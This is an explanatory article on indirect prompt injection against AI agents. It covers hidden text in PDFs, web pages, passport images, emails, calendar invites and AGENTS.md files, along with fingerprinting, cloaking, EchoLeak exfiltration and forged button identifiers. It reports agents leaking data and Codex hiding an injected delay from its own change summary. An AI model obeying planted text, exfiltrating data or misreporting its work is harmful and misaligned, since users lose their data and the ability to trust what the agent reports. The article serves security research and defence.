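# Attacks that hide commands in the data AI agents read, tailored to the agent

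## How an AI agent reads data, and why data can act as a command

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece) that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until its task is complete. Companies offer agents that handle email, browse the web and write code. All of these jobs require the agent to read text written by people its user has never met, and a stranger can word that text to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Many of their test cases bluntly order the agent to abandon its task, using the same words for every agent. Researchers increasingly study attackers who learn how one particular agent works and then write text that makes a harmful action look like routine work.

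Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise her three new messages. A colleague has moved a meeting, the building manager has announced a fire drill, and a stranger has sent an offer to sell office plants. The plant seller wants the summary to list his offer first and mark it urgent. He would do little harm if he succeeded, but an attacker who wanted the assistant to forward confidential mail would also send an email for it to read.

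### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows, which also fits the email assistant. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the worker's request. It converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and passes them to the model. The model returns new tokens, which the software converts back into text. That text is either a final answer or a request to use a tool.

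The model has no mail to summarise yet, so it requests a call to the email tool. The surrounding software makes the call, appends the three emails to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model might then check the calendar for the meeting that moved, which repeats the cycle, or write the summary, which ends it.

In Codex, each new prompt is an exact copy of the previous one with new material added at the end, unless the conversation becomes so long that the software has to condense it. The plant seller's email therefore stays in the prompt for every later decision in the task. If the worker next asks the assistant to answer her colleague, the prompt for that request still includes the email. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each decision to make one draws on everything the earlier calls brought in.

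### What the model receives

The agent context is all the text the model receives at a given step. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, divides it into four parts.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer text | The assistant's developer | Rules of conduct, description of the email tool |
| User text | The user | The request for a summary |
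| The agent's own history | The model | The request to fetch new mail |
| Text from the environment | Tools, and outsiders whose words the tools retrieve | The three emails, with their senders and identifiers |

The data in the last row comes from more than one author, even within a single email. The mail service generates the message's identifier and fills in the sender's address, while the plant seller writes the subject line and body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call the service's part trusted data and the seller's part untrusted data, assuming that the mail service works properly. Injection points are the fields that an outsider can write to.

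All four parts reach the model as text. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the complete prompt of one simple agent. It contains the user's name and email address, the time, the tools, a format for recording each step, the question, and a space at the bottom where the results accumulate. More elaborate formats label each message with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software still joins these messages into one continuous sequence, in which only special markers tell them apart. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, processes an email in the same way as an instruction from the developer.

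Developers train models to respect the labels. Under the usual scheme, the instruction hierarchy, system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's take precedence over any in third-party content (Gong, Wang and colleagues, *On Task, Off Track*, 2026). This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in an email, but does not prevent it from doing so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published order of authority as partly a target, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully conform to it, in part because no training process can cover every situation.

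*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much role labels count inside a model. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role label in turn, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied it to text written in the style of a user's message but labeled as a tool's output. In one of the models, the classifier rated such text 88 percent user and 9 percent tool, which means that style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The plant seller fully controls the style of his email, even though he cannot change its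 label.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first referred to attacks by people typing directly to a model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's input and tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in outside data, and when the agent reads it, the text changes the agent's behaviour against the wishes of the user, who is now the victim.

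An indirect attacker needs very little access. The attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cannot see or change the user's request, the system prompt or the model, and can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, an attachment or a database cell. In the same threat model, the attacker also tries to hide the attack, because it is weaker if the user notices it at once. The plant seller, for example, would want the summary to look the same as on any other morning.

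*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection to the literature in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompts. The paper pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write to those sources can reach the model remotely. The researchers built a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes, and gave it prepared content to retrieve. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, by hiding text in the code of a web page open beside it. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed similar text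 hidden in the page.

Greshake and colleagues' lasting contribution was to change who counts as an attacker. They demonstrated the attacks on models that are now several generations old, and did not measure how often the attacks worked. One attack planted text in a software package to influence the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs.

A stranger's text can mislead an agent by passing for an instruction. For example, the plant seller might add a line asking the assistant to list his offer first. If the model treats that line as though the office worker had written it, the attack is an instruction injection. Most research and defences deal with this kind of attack.

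In agent data injection, the model mistakes the attacker's data for trusted data. The plant seller writes his email so that the model reads part of it as a separate message from the worker's colleague, recommending his plants. The email contains no instruction, and the assistant does exactly what the worker asked, but her summary reports a recommendation her colleague never made. The model has failed to distinguish what the mail service recorded from what the seller typed. Choi and colleagues, who introduced the term and tested such attacks on commercial agents, argue that defences built to separate instructions from data miss this case because the forged message doesn't have to pass for an instruction.

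### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Engineers have dealt with a similar confusion before. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds each command by joining the programmer's fixed wording to whatever name a visitor types into a form. By typing suitable punctuation, a visitor can end the name early and add a command of his own, which the database runs. This is called SQL injection, and programmers can reliably prevent it with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains. This works because the database uses a deterministic parser, a component that applies fixed rules of grammar. Those rules give commands and values different places, and the programmer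 can rely on the parser to follow them.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025), because it leads experienced engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A language model has no separate machinery for instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a parameterised query would have nothing to act on. Developers can mark the emails as data, which he accepts makes attacks harder, but the same predictor has to interpret the marks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

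He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The plant seller can only send an email, but the assistant can read the whole mailbox and perhaps send from it. On this view, designers should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and should limit what it can do when that happens.

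Unlike a database, which can store a name without processing what it means, an agent has to process an email's meaning to summarise it. For some requests, the email also determines what the agent should do. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her message. An agent that treated the message purely as data could not carry out the request. Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would be unsuitable for tasks like this, because the user wants some of the data to guide the action.

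*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves a limit on how reliably a detector can tell trusted from untrusted text using a model's internal representations. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word like "write" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger typed it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. TV is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. With a TV of 0.98, for example, the best possible detector would still be wrong 1% of the time. Pant, Lohani and Kumar add that attention mixes untrusted text into the same computation that decides on tool calls,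 and that a finite amount of training cannot check the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The overlap is a fact for single-word embeddings, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the richer representations deeper in the model, where decisions take shape. The theorem also doesn't quantify the error, which could be small in practice. It applies when two texts with the same meaning lead to different decisions because they are encoded differently, so it largely excludes a plainly worded email that deceives through its meaning. The proof does not cover systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, and David C likewise puts his hopes in safeguards outside the model.

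### The attacker who knows the agent

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the assistant to do this. The plant seller could write one paragraph telling any AI that reads it to stop what it is doing and praise his plants, then paste it into all his emails and web pages. When the assistant has been asked to summarize the morning's mail, such a paragraph is obviously out of place.

An agent-aware adversary tailors the text to a particular agent's tools, data formats and habits. If the plant seller knows that this assistant opens its summaries with a list of deadlines, he can present his offer as a deadline. The assistant then lists the offer with the real deadlines in its morning summary.

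The literature has no settled name for this attacker. Researchers speak of adaptive, targeted or context-aware attacks, and the terms overlap without matching:

- "Context-aware" comes closest. Weng and colleagues use it for text written to fit the task in hand, such as a note in an electricity bill that asks for an additional service charge when the agent is already about to make a payment. The extra payment uses the same tool as the legitimate one.
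- "Adaptive" usually refers to the defence. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* an adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes to evade it, while a "static" attacker knows only the tool names and the agent's general behaviour. That static attacker already knows enough to be agent-aware.
- "Targeted", as Greshake and colleagues use it, describes the choice of victim, for example the recipients of one email as against the public at large.
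- "Near-target" is a newer coinage. Gong and colleagues apply it to attacks whose result closely resembles a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement that is accurate except for the starting time. It describes the outcome that the attacker wants and leaves open how much he knows.

Knowing the agent's exact task may not help an attacker. Hofer and colleagues compared attack texts optimised for one exact task with texts optimised to work across many tasks, and the general texts did as well or better. They suggest this is because the agent's context already contains the tool descriptions and other details that an attack needs, so the text only has to steer the model towards using them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text that businesses plant to steer a customer's agent. The planted text held no private information about the customer, and the agent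 supplied the personal reasoning from what it was already allowed to see. By the same logic, the plant seller may not need to know what else is in the inbox.

But the comparison does not show that an attacker who is ignorant of the agent does as well as an informed one. Hofer and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker knew the agent's tools, prompt templates and conventions for calling tools, so both kinds of text came from an informed attacker. Familiarity with the model also mattered, since texts they optimised on small open models failed to carry over to GPT-5.

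Experiments often give the attacker this knowledge. Participants in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and were told which tool call to aim for. In one scenario, similar to the office worker's, the planted text had to make an agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers acknowledge that attackers outside a competition see much less and would have to discover details such as tool names and email identifiers through separate reconnaissance.

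## What an attacker learns about a particular agent

An attacker has to learn something about the office worker's assistant before he can tailor a text to it. *From Assistant to Adversary*, NVIDIA's account of work its researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, starts from the same point. To attack a coding agent, one first has to understand what it can do, how it tends to behave and what people use it for. Much of this is ordinary product knowledge, which the plant seller could get by reading the assistant's help pages, or by subscribing to it and watching how it summarises his own mail.

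### Facts that make an attack specific

Planted text does nothing unless the agent reads it, so an attacker wants to know which outside data the agent reads. NVIDIA's researchers learned this about the coding tool Cursor from its system prompt, where the developers encouraged the model to read a project's issues (bug reports and their discussion) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). On a public project, strangers can write both. Withholding the system prompt would not have kept this secret for long, since anyone who uses the tool can see what it reads. A developer can do more by having the agent read fewer sources. An assistant that summarised only mail from the worker's existing contacts would never read the plant seller's offer, but it would also skip the first message from a new customer.

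The agent's tools determine how much harm it can do when misled. If the assistant can only read mail, the plant seller can distort a summary. If it can also send mail, he can try to obtain the contents of the mailbox. An attacker who knows the tools can avoid requesting actions the agent can't perform, and can pick one it would be taking anyway. Developers can keep the tool descriptions private, but the model still receives them, so a planted text may be able to use them.

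It is unclear whether giving the tools unusual names would help. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It changed tool names in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark that plants attacks in simulated email, banking and travel tasks, to see how far the results depended on wording. Renaming the tools that an attack needed lowered its success only slightly. Performance on ordinary tasks shifted more, although some of that may have come from changes in the model service over time. The experiment tested the benchmark rather than a defence, so it does not show whether secret names would stop an attacker whose text quotes the old ones.

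Each tool also returns its results in a particular layout. The email tool, for instance, labels the sender, subject and body of every message the same way. An attacker who knows the layout can imitate it inside the part he is allowed to write, which is how agent data injection works. The model needs the layout to tell a sender from a subject line, so the developer cannot hide it from the model, but can change parts of it from one run to the next.

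An attacker can also learn which tasks users usually give the agent. The benchmark *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) casts its attackers as legitimate participants, such as vendors, buyers or contributors to a code project, who can foresee which decisions their data will inform. A vendor can expect an agent to read his quote when it chooses a supplier. He doesn't need to give the agent a new task, because he profits if it chooses badly or gets a detail of the order wrong. Companies can hardly keep these tasks secret when they advertise their agents as able to do them. But they can keep a customer's internal records and routines private, and have the agent check quotes against records that the vendor cannot write to.

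Many agents ask for the user's approval before certain actions, and an attacker who knows which ones can aim for an action that needs no approval. *PolicySniff* (2026) treats the approval policy as something an outsider may be able to infer, but does not test whether knowing it makes planted text more successful. The wording of the approval request also matters. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked before clicking but did not say which element it was about to click or why. The coding agents they tested showed the command and the model's reasons for it, but the model had drawn those reasons from the forged data. Hiding the approval rules from attackers would be difficult because every user encounters them, but a browser agent that named the element it was about to click would at least give the user something to check.

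Researchers have directly measured the value of very few of these facts. The best-studied are the names of the user and the model, which an attacker can use to make an instruction look like a personal message. In *AgentDojo*, knowing both names raised the success rate by 1.9 points, but wrong guesses, such as addressing GPT-4o as Claude, weakened the attack significantly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 12.7 percent of the time with no names, 15.8 percent with the user's real name, 14.3 percent with the model's, and 11.1 percent when either name was wrong.

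Names seem to matter even less with recent models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested models on ten tasks in which the agent reads something another person wrote, such as the subject line of a friend's payment, with four runs of each task per model. The older attack had no effect on any model, even with the right names filled in. Every model acted most often on an instruction that came openly from the other person. An attacker may therefore gain more from knowing who normally writes the text in a record than from knowing the model's name.

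### What the studies let their attackers know

Published success rates depend heavily on how much of this knowledge the researchers gave the attacker. The public competition run by the security company Gray Swan gave attackers a relatively large amount. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attackers, keeps the agent's private instructions hidden but lets the attacker learn from the agent's responses to earlier attempts.

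| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | The conversation so far, the tools used in it, the exact tool call to cause | Full tool definitions; a second turn |
| Gong and colleagues | The user's request, tool descriptions, starting state, a correct answer and the scoring criteria | The model's internals |
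| Hofer and colleagues | Tools, prompt templates and calling conventions; in some tests also the exact task or the model's weights | In other tests, the task or the weights |
| Choi and colleagues | The format of the data the agent reads | Control of the agent, its system prompt and the user's request |
| *Agent Hacks Agents* | The task's context, which agent is the target, the public tool interface | The model's internals, private instructions and safety logic |
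| *Beyond Instruction Override* | The public structure of the environment and the decisions his data may inform | The exact task, other people's private records, the agent's reasoning |

Since real attackers see less than the participants did, the competition's organisers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The bound is not strict, because participants never saw the full tool definitions, which Hofer and colleagues' attacker has, and had to keep each attack concealed in the agent's final answer. An attacker who had more information, or who did not mind being discovered, might do better.

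Gong and colleagues gave their attack generator even more help, including an accepted answer to the task, which they acknowledge goes beyond knowing what the user asked for. This suits their near-target attacks, but a real attacker would have to work out what a correct result looks like.

The vendor in *Beyond Instruction Override* is closer to a real outsider, but he does not know what the user will ask, so he cannot make sure that the agent ever reaches the decision he wants to influence. The researchers therefore pair each attack with a task that includes that decision, and measure success only in those cases. Multiplying that success rate by the share of all tasks that involve the decision gives an estimate of how often the attack would work in practice. If one task in five involved choosing a supplier, and the attack worked in half of those, the vendor would succeed in one run out of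 ten.

Choi and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the data format. They argue that this is realistic because many agents are open source or run on the user's own machine. The argument is convincing for those agents but weaker for formats that exist only on a company's servers, and they concede that these are the hardest case.

### Recognising an AI visitor

An attacker who runs a website can also learn about the agents that visit it. One way is fingerprinting, which means identifying a visitor from the traces it leaves. Fingerprinting is often unnecessary, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their page fetchers send a distinctive name with every request so that site owners can decide whether to admit them.

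Agents that operate an ordinary browser often send no such name, but their behaviour still distinguishes them. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website they had built. They then trained a classifier to identify which agent made each visit, or whether a person did. They measured its accuracy by F1, which combines how many of its identifications are right with how many visits it catches, and equals 1 when it makes no mistakes. Using only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, the classifier scored about 0.8. With typing, scrolling and mouse movement, it scored above 0.999. For example, some agents pasted whole phrases where people typed unevenly, and agents scrolled in jumps.

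Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, so a site that relies on standard tools may not notice most of them. Wang and colleagues caution that they covered few agents and tasks, and that future agents may behave more like people. Much of this research is meant to help site owners, but the same methods would also help an attacker. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for example, which also identifies agents from network traffic and browser behaviour, is a response to unauthorised copying of web content.

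A site may be able to tell which model is behind an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 models as they looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. When all the models used the same browser-control software, a classifier's F1 ranged from 0.45 for the model it recognised least well to 0.96 for the one it recognised best, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The classifier did little better than chance on agents running different control software, but training it on both kinds raised its F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81.

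Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that this knowledge would let an attacker choose among texts already known to work on the agent's model. Their experiments measured identification, not the attacks that might follow. They also tested random delays between the agent's actions as a defence. The delays made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy.

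### Showing the agent a different page

A site that recognises an agent can send it a different page from the one people see at the same address, a practice called cloaking. Website owners have long used cloaking to deceive search engines, but people who clicked on a search result still saw the page and might notice the mismatch, whereas the user of an AI agent may read only the agent's answer.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how an attacker could combine fingerprinting with cloaking, and tests this on an internal website. People who opened the site saw ordinary software documentation. A coding agent saw a page that required it to identify itself with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The agent then received the real documentation, so the user would notice nothing wrong. The attack worked on Cursor with each of three models from 2025. The paper doesn't report the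 number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

Cloaking can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. The AI security company SPLX describes two staged tests in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). In one, its researchers created a website for a fictional designer and served AI visitors a version that accused her of sabotage and ethical violations. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

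In the other test, Atlas rated five invented job candidates on a 100-point scale. One candidate's page showed AI visitors an inflated résumé, and she came first with 88. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26, while the other four scores stayed the same. SPLX sells protection against this kind of problem and reports only one ranking for each set of résumés, but the unchanged scores make the inflated résumé the likely cause of her higher score. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that scammers could use the method to show agents false prices or discounts.

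*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what popular sites sent to a browser with what they sent to an otherwise identical visitor that gave an AI agent's name. Because web pages change constantly, the researchers also fetched each page several times as a browser and counted only differences larger than that normal variation. In October 2026 they obtained valid comparisons for 4,705 of the most visited sites. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page on 74 percent of them, a refusal on 21 percent and an altered page on 5 percent. An unknown bot received altered pages on 2.9 percent of sites, so most of the alterations were not specific to AI.

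Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was addressed to AI systems and that they did not send to browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and a third served a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a large news publisher, served a bank's sponsored copy. Chen and colleagues connect this case with public reports about *Time*. In July 2026, the magazine began placing advertisements in text-only versions of its pages made for AI systems, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Lane (2026) confirmed this in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* by requesting the pages himself. *Time* labels the advertisements as sponsored and aims to influence what AI systems tell people about a brand. A user who reads only the agent's answer may never see the label.

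Agent-only content is therefore in commercial use, but the survey found no site using it to hijack an agent. Chen and colleagues list a defamatory biography among earlier reports of cloaking, but that was SPLX's own test page. The survey could easily have missed a real attack. It covered mostly popular sites, and an attacker's page may have few visitors. The researchers also could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, which a careful attacker might check for.

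Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors. This would conflict with efforts to make agents identify themselves honestly, but sites already give agents a reason to hide. Chen and colleagues found that when sites refused software that used an AI name, 61 percent of the refusals disappeared once the same software called itself Chrome. They recommend cryptographic proof of identity, which would help honest agents gain access but would also tell a hostile site exactly who was visiting. They also suggest that an AI service fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy, which would not require the agent to hide.

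### Hidden designs and unpredictable values

Most of what an attacker wants to know about an agent is hard to hide. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design. They follow a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in the nineteenth century, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Choi and colleagues tested an attack that depends on predicting the identifiers a web agent's software gives to buttons. The software turns each page into a list of elements and gives every button an identifier. To click a button, the model outputs its identifier, and the software looks up the real button. In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, the identifiers were numbers that increased in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number. The attacker could then write a product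 review that imitated a harmless button with the same number, and an agent trying to load more reviews would buy the product. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which generated its identifiers at random while running.

An attacker who reads Choi and colleagues' description of the design Atlas used still has to guess a value that does not exist until the victim's agent opens the page. A fixed layout stops protecting users once someone discovers it, because the same knowledge then works against all of them until the developer changes the product. In their own tests of this defence, Choi and colleagues used random values six characters long. If each character can be any of 26 letters or ten digits, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. The protection lasts only while the value stays unknown, and a correct guess made the attack on web pages work again.

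Random identifiers stop the forged button because the button has to match one exact value. Fingerprinting only needs a pattern that survives the noise, which may be why random delays did so little against a retrained classifier. Random identifiers also cannot help when the page's content is false, and the browser that resisted the forged button still repeated SPLX's invented accusations.

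## Where instructions are hidden: documents, messages, code and tool responses

To use cloaking, an attacker has to run a website and recognise the agents that visit it. An attacker can get much the same effect with an ordinary file, because a person sees the displayed page while an AI assistant usually receives only the text that a program extracts from the file. The attacker can add words that the program extracts but the page does not display. Scientists at Google DeepMind call attacks that exploit this difference "content injection", according to SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*.

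Much planted text is visible, but in places where the agent looks and the user rarely does, such as the description of a calendar entry or the documentation of a software library. Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file can carry planted instructions.

### Documents and web pages

Anyone whose files the agent opens can put text in front of it, for example a supplier who sends a quote or the owner of a web page. A PDF file contains instructions for drawing characters and shapes, and usually also a layer of text that software can extract separately. This layer lets people search a document, copy from it or have it read aloud, but it doesn't have to match what the page shows.

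Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used this gap to add a sixth problem to an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge. He gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, one version with the extra problem in its text layer and one without, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet each time. The two versions looked the same on paper. Both assistants solved only the printed problems when given the ordinary version. When given the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem and noted on the answer sheet that it was not part of the visible quiz.

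The text layer also contained requests addressed to an AI, such as one to state its provider and version. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these, but both accepted the addition that looked like another quiz question.

Howard regards this as a security problem because text the user could not see had added to the task. But the assistants' behaviour is easy to defend, because he had asked for a complete answer sheet, the extra problem was harmless, and they said where it came from. He ran each assistant once on each version, so the test shows that hidden text can add to an agent's work but not how often it does.

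Web pages have a similar gap. A page's code contains both its words and the style rules that determine whether and how the browser displays them. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) found that every text extractor he tried kept the words and ignored the style rules. White text on a white background and paragraphs that the browser never shows therefore come out like any other text.

On 15 September 2026 Saxton put up a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers. Five were invisible to people, and the sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. The extractor discarded two of the invisible ones, one in a code comment and the other in an image's text description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, alongside the prices and collection days. The six included instructions to run a command, email his configuration files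 to an outside address and tell him that the £52 subscription was free.

Saxton then asked the AI system he runs at home about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, messages or agents.

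Hiding text from people was easy in both tests, but it did not make the models obey. The requests they ignored were mostly unrelated to the task, whereas Howard's sixth problem fitted the quiz. This difference in wording is a plausible explanation, but there were too few runs to confirm it. Saxton does not rely on the model's refusals, since the next page will be worded differently.

An agent could instead work from a picture of the page, which would leave out any text the page does not show, but pictures can carry instructions too. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes a mock-up of a bank's identity check for new customers. The customer uploads a photograph of a passport, and character-recognition software turns it into text. An agent whose model receives the text but not the image then copies the name, date of birth and other fields into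 a database.

The researchers added text to a passport image, worded as a routine note about processing the record. The agent looked up other customers' passport details and wrote them into a field of the attacker's own record, which the website showed him to confirm. A bank customer can see only his own record, but the agent could read and change the whole database.

To find out how widely this worked, the researchers generated 200 such texts and tried each one once on 13 models. Most of the vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data at least once. One leak in 200 tries is a low bar, but it shows that the weakness is not limited to one company's models. The researchers had built the pipeline themselves, so there was no vendor to fix it.

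### Email and calendar entries

Anyone who knows the office worker's address can write to her inbox. Her assistant reads every new message, but other assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot for office software, search the mailbox for messages that seem relevant. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her email, files and Teams chats for related passages and adds them to the agent context. A stranger's email can therefore enter the context long after it arrived, when the employee is asking about something else.

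The best-known attack on this design is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security discovered in January 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, describes how a single email from outside a company could cause Copilot to send the company's confidential information to the attacker. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual, and did not need to open the email or click on anything.

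To get the email past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections, the researchers worded its instructions as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also had to select the email from everything else in the mailbox. The researchers could not see how its search worked, so they wrote a long email that covered many subjects employees ask about, such as leave and training for new staff. Some part of it was then likely to match whatever the employee asked.

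Once the email was in the context, Copilot gathered sensitive information from the rest of the context and placed it in the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the information out. Microsoft had tried to prevent this kind of leak by removing outside links from Copilot's answers and allowing the page to load images only from approved addresses. But the link filter did not recognise every way of writing a link, and one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker's server.

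An employee who opened the email would have found odd but readable office instructions, since no formatting hid them. The researchers concealed the attack by getting Copilot to omit the email as a source in its answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim Security reported the problem privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

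Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. Researchers demonstrated it on a real product, Copilot, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics, but does not give a success rate.

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft published an account of its defences in which it accepts that some injections will get past its filters and describes blocking the routes by which data can leave. Such routes continue to turn up, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a later flaw in the same product that also let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft has fully mitigated that flaw. Both flaws are officially labelled "command injection", though the label also covers attacks unrelated to language models.

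Strangers can send calendar invitations containing text they wrote, just as they can send emails. Someone glancing at her calendar sees a meeting's title and time, but has to open the entry to read the description. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that Google's assistant Gemini read the titles, descriptions, attendees and times of events to answer questions about the user's schedule.

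Researchers at Miggo Security put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. They took effect only when the user asked Gemini about her schedule. Gemini then summarised her private meetings and saved the summary in the description of a new event. An attacker could obtain the summary through that event, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. SC Media reports that Google confirmed the finding and fixed the vulnerability. Researchers at SafeBreach had earlier used a calendar invitation to hijack Gemini and control smart home devices, according to Android Authority.

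### Code repositories

A coding agent works in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. The project's developers write most of these files, but on a public project strangers can propose changes or report bugs. Most programs also rely on dependencies, which are libraries of other people's code that the developer's computer downloads automatically. A developer who uses dozens of libraries will seldom have read them, but an agent may read any file that seems relevant to its task.

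Some files exist to instruct the agent. Codex and similar tools look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers explain how the project works and which conventions to follow. The agent treats the file's contents as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack in which a malicious library wrote this file.

The researchers set up a small program that printed a greeting and depended on a library they had written for the test, then asked Codex to change the greeting. During setup, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex, much as a cloaking website checks its visitors, and did nothing if it wasn't. Inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to report it. Codex added the delay, along with a code comment with instructions for any AI summarising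 the change to leave the delay out, and the summary did not mention it.

The instructions in AGENTS.md were blunt and even claimed authority over the user's request. The instructions on Saxton's page were also blunt, but they failed. The models and tests differed, but one likely reason for the different results is that Codex normally gets instructions from AGENTS.md, whereas a page about bins would not normally contain any.

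A developer who read only the summary would have seen a description of the change she had asked for. If she had looked at the altered lines, she would have found both the delay and the comment. She would also have noticed a problem if she had run the program, which still printed the old greeting because the planted file had excluded her request.

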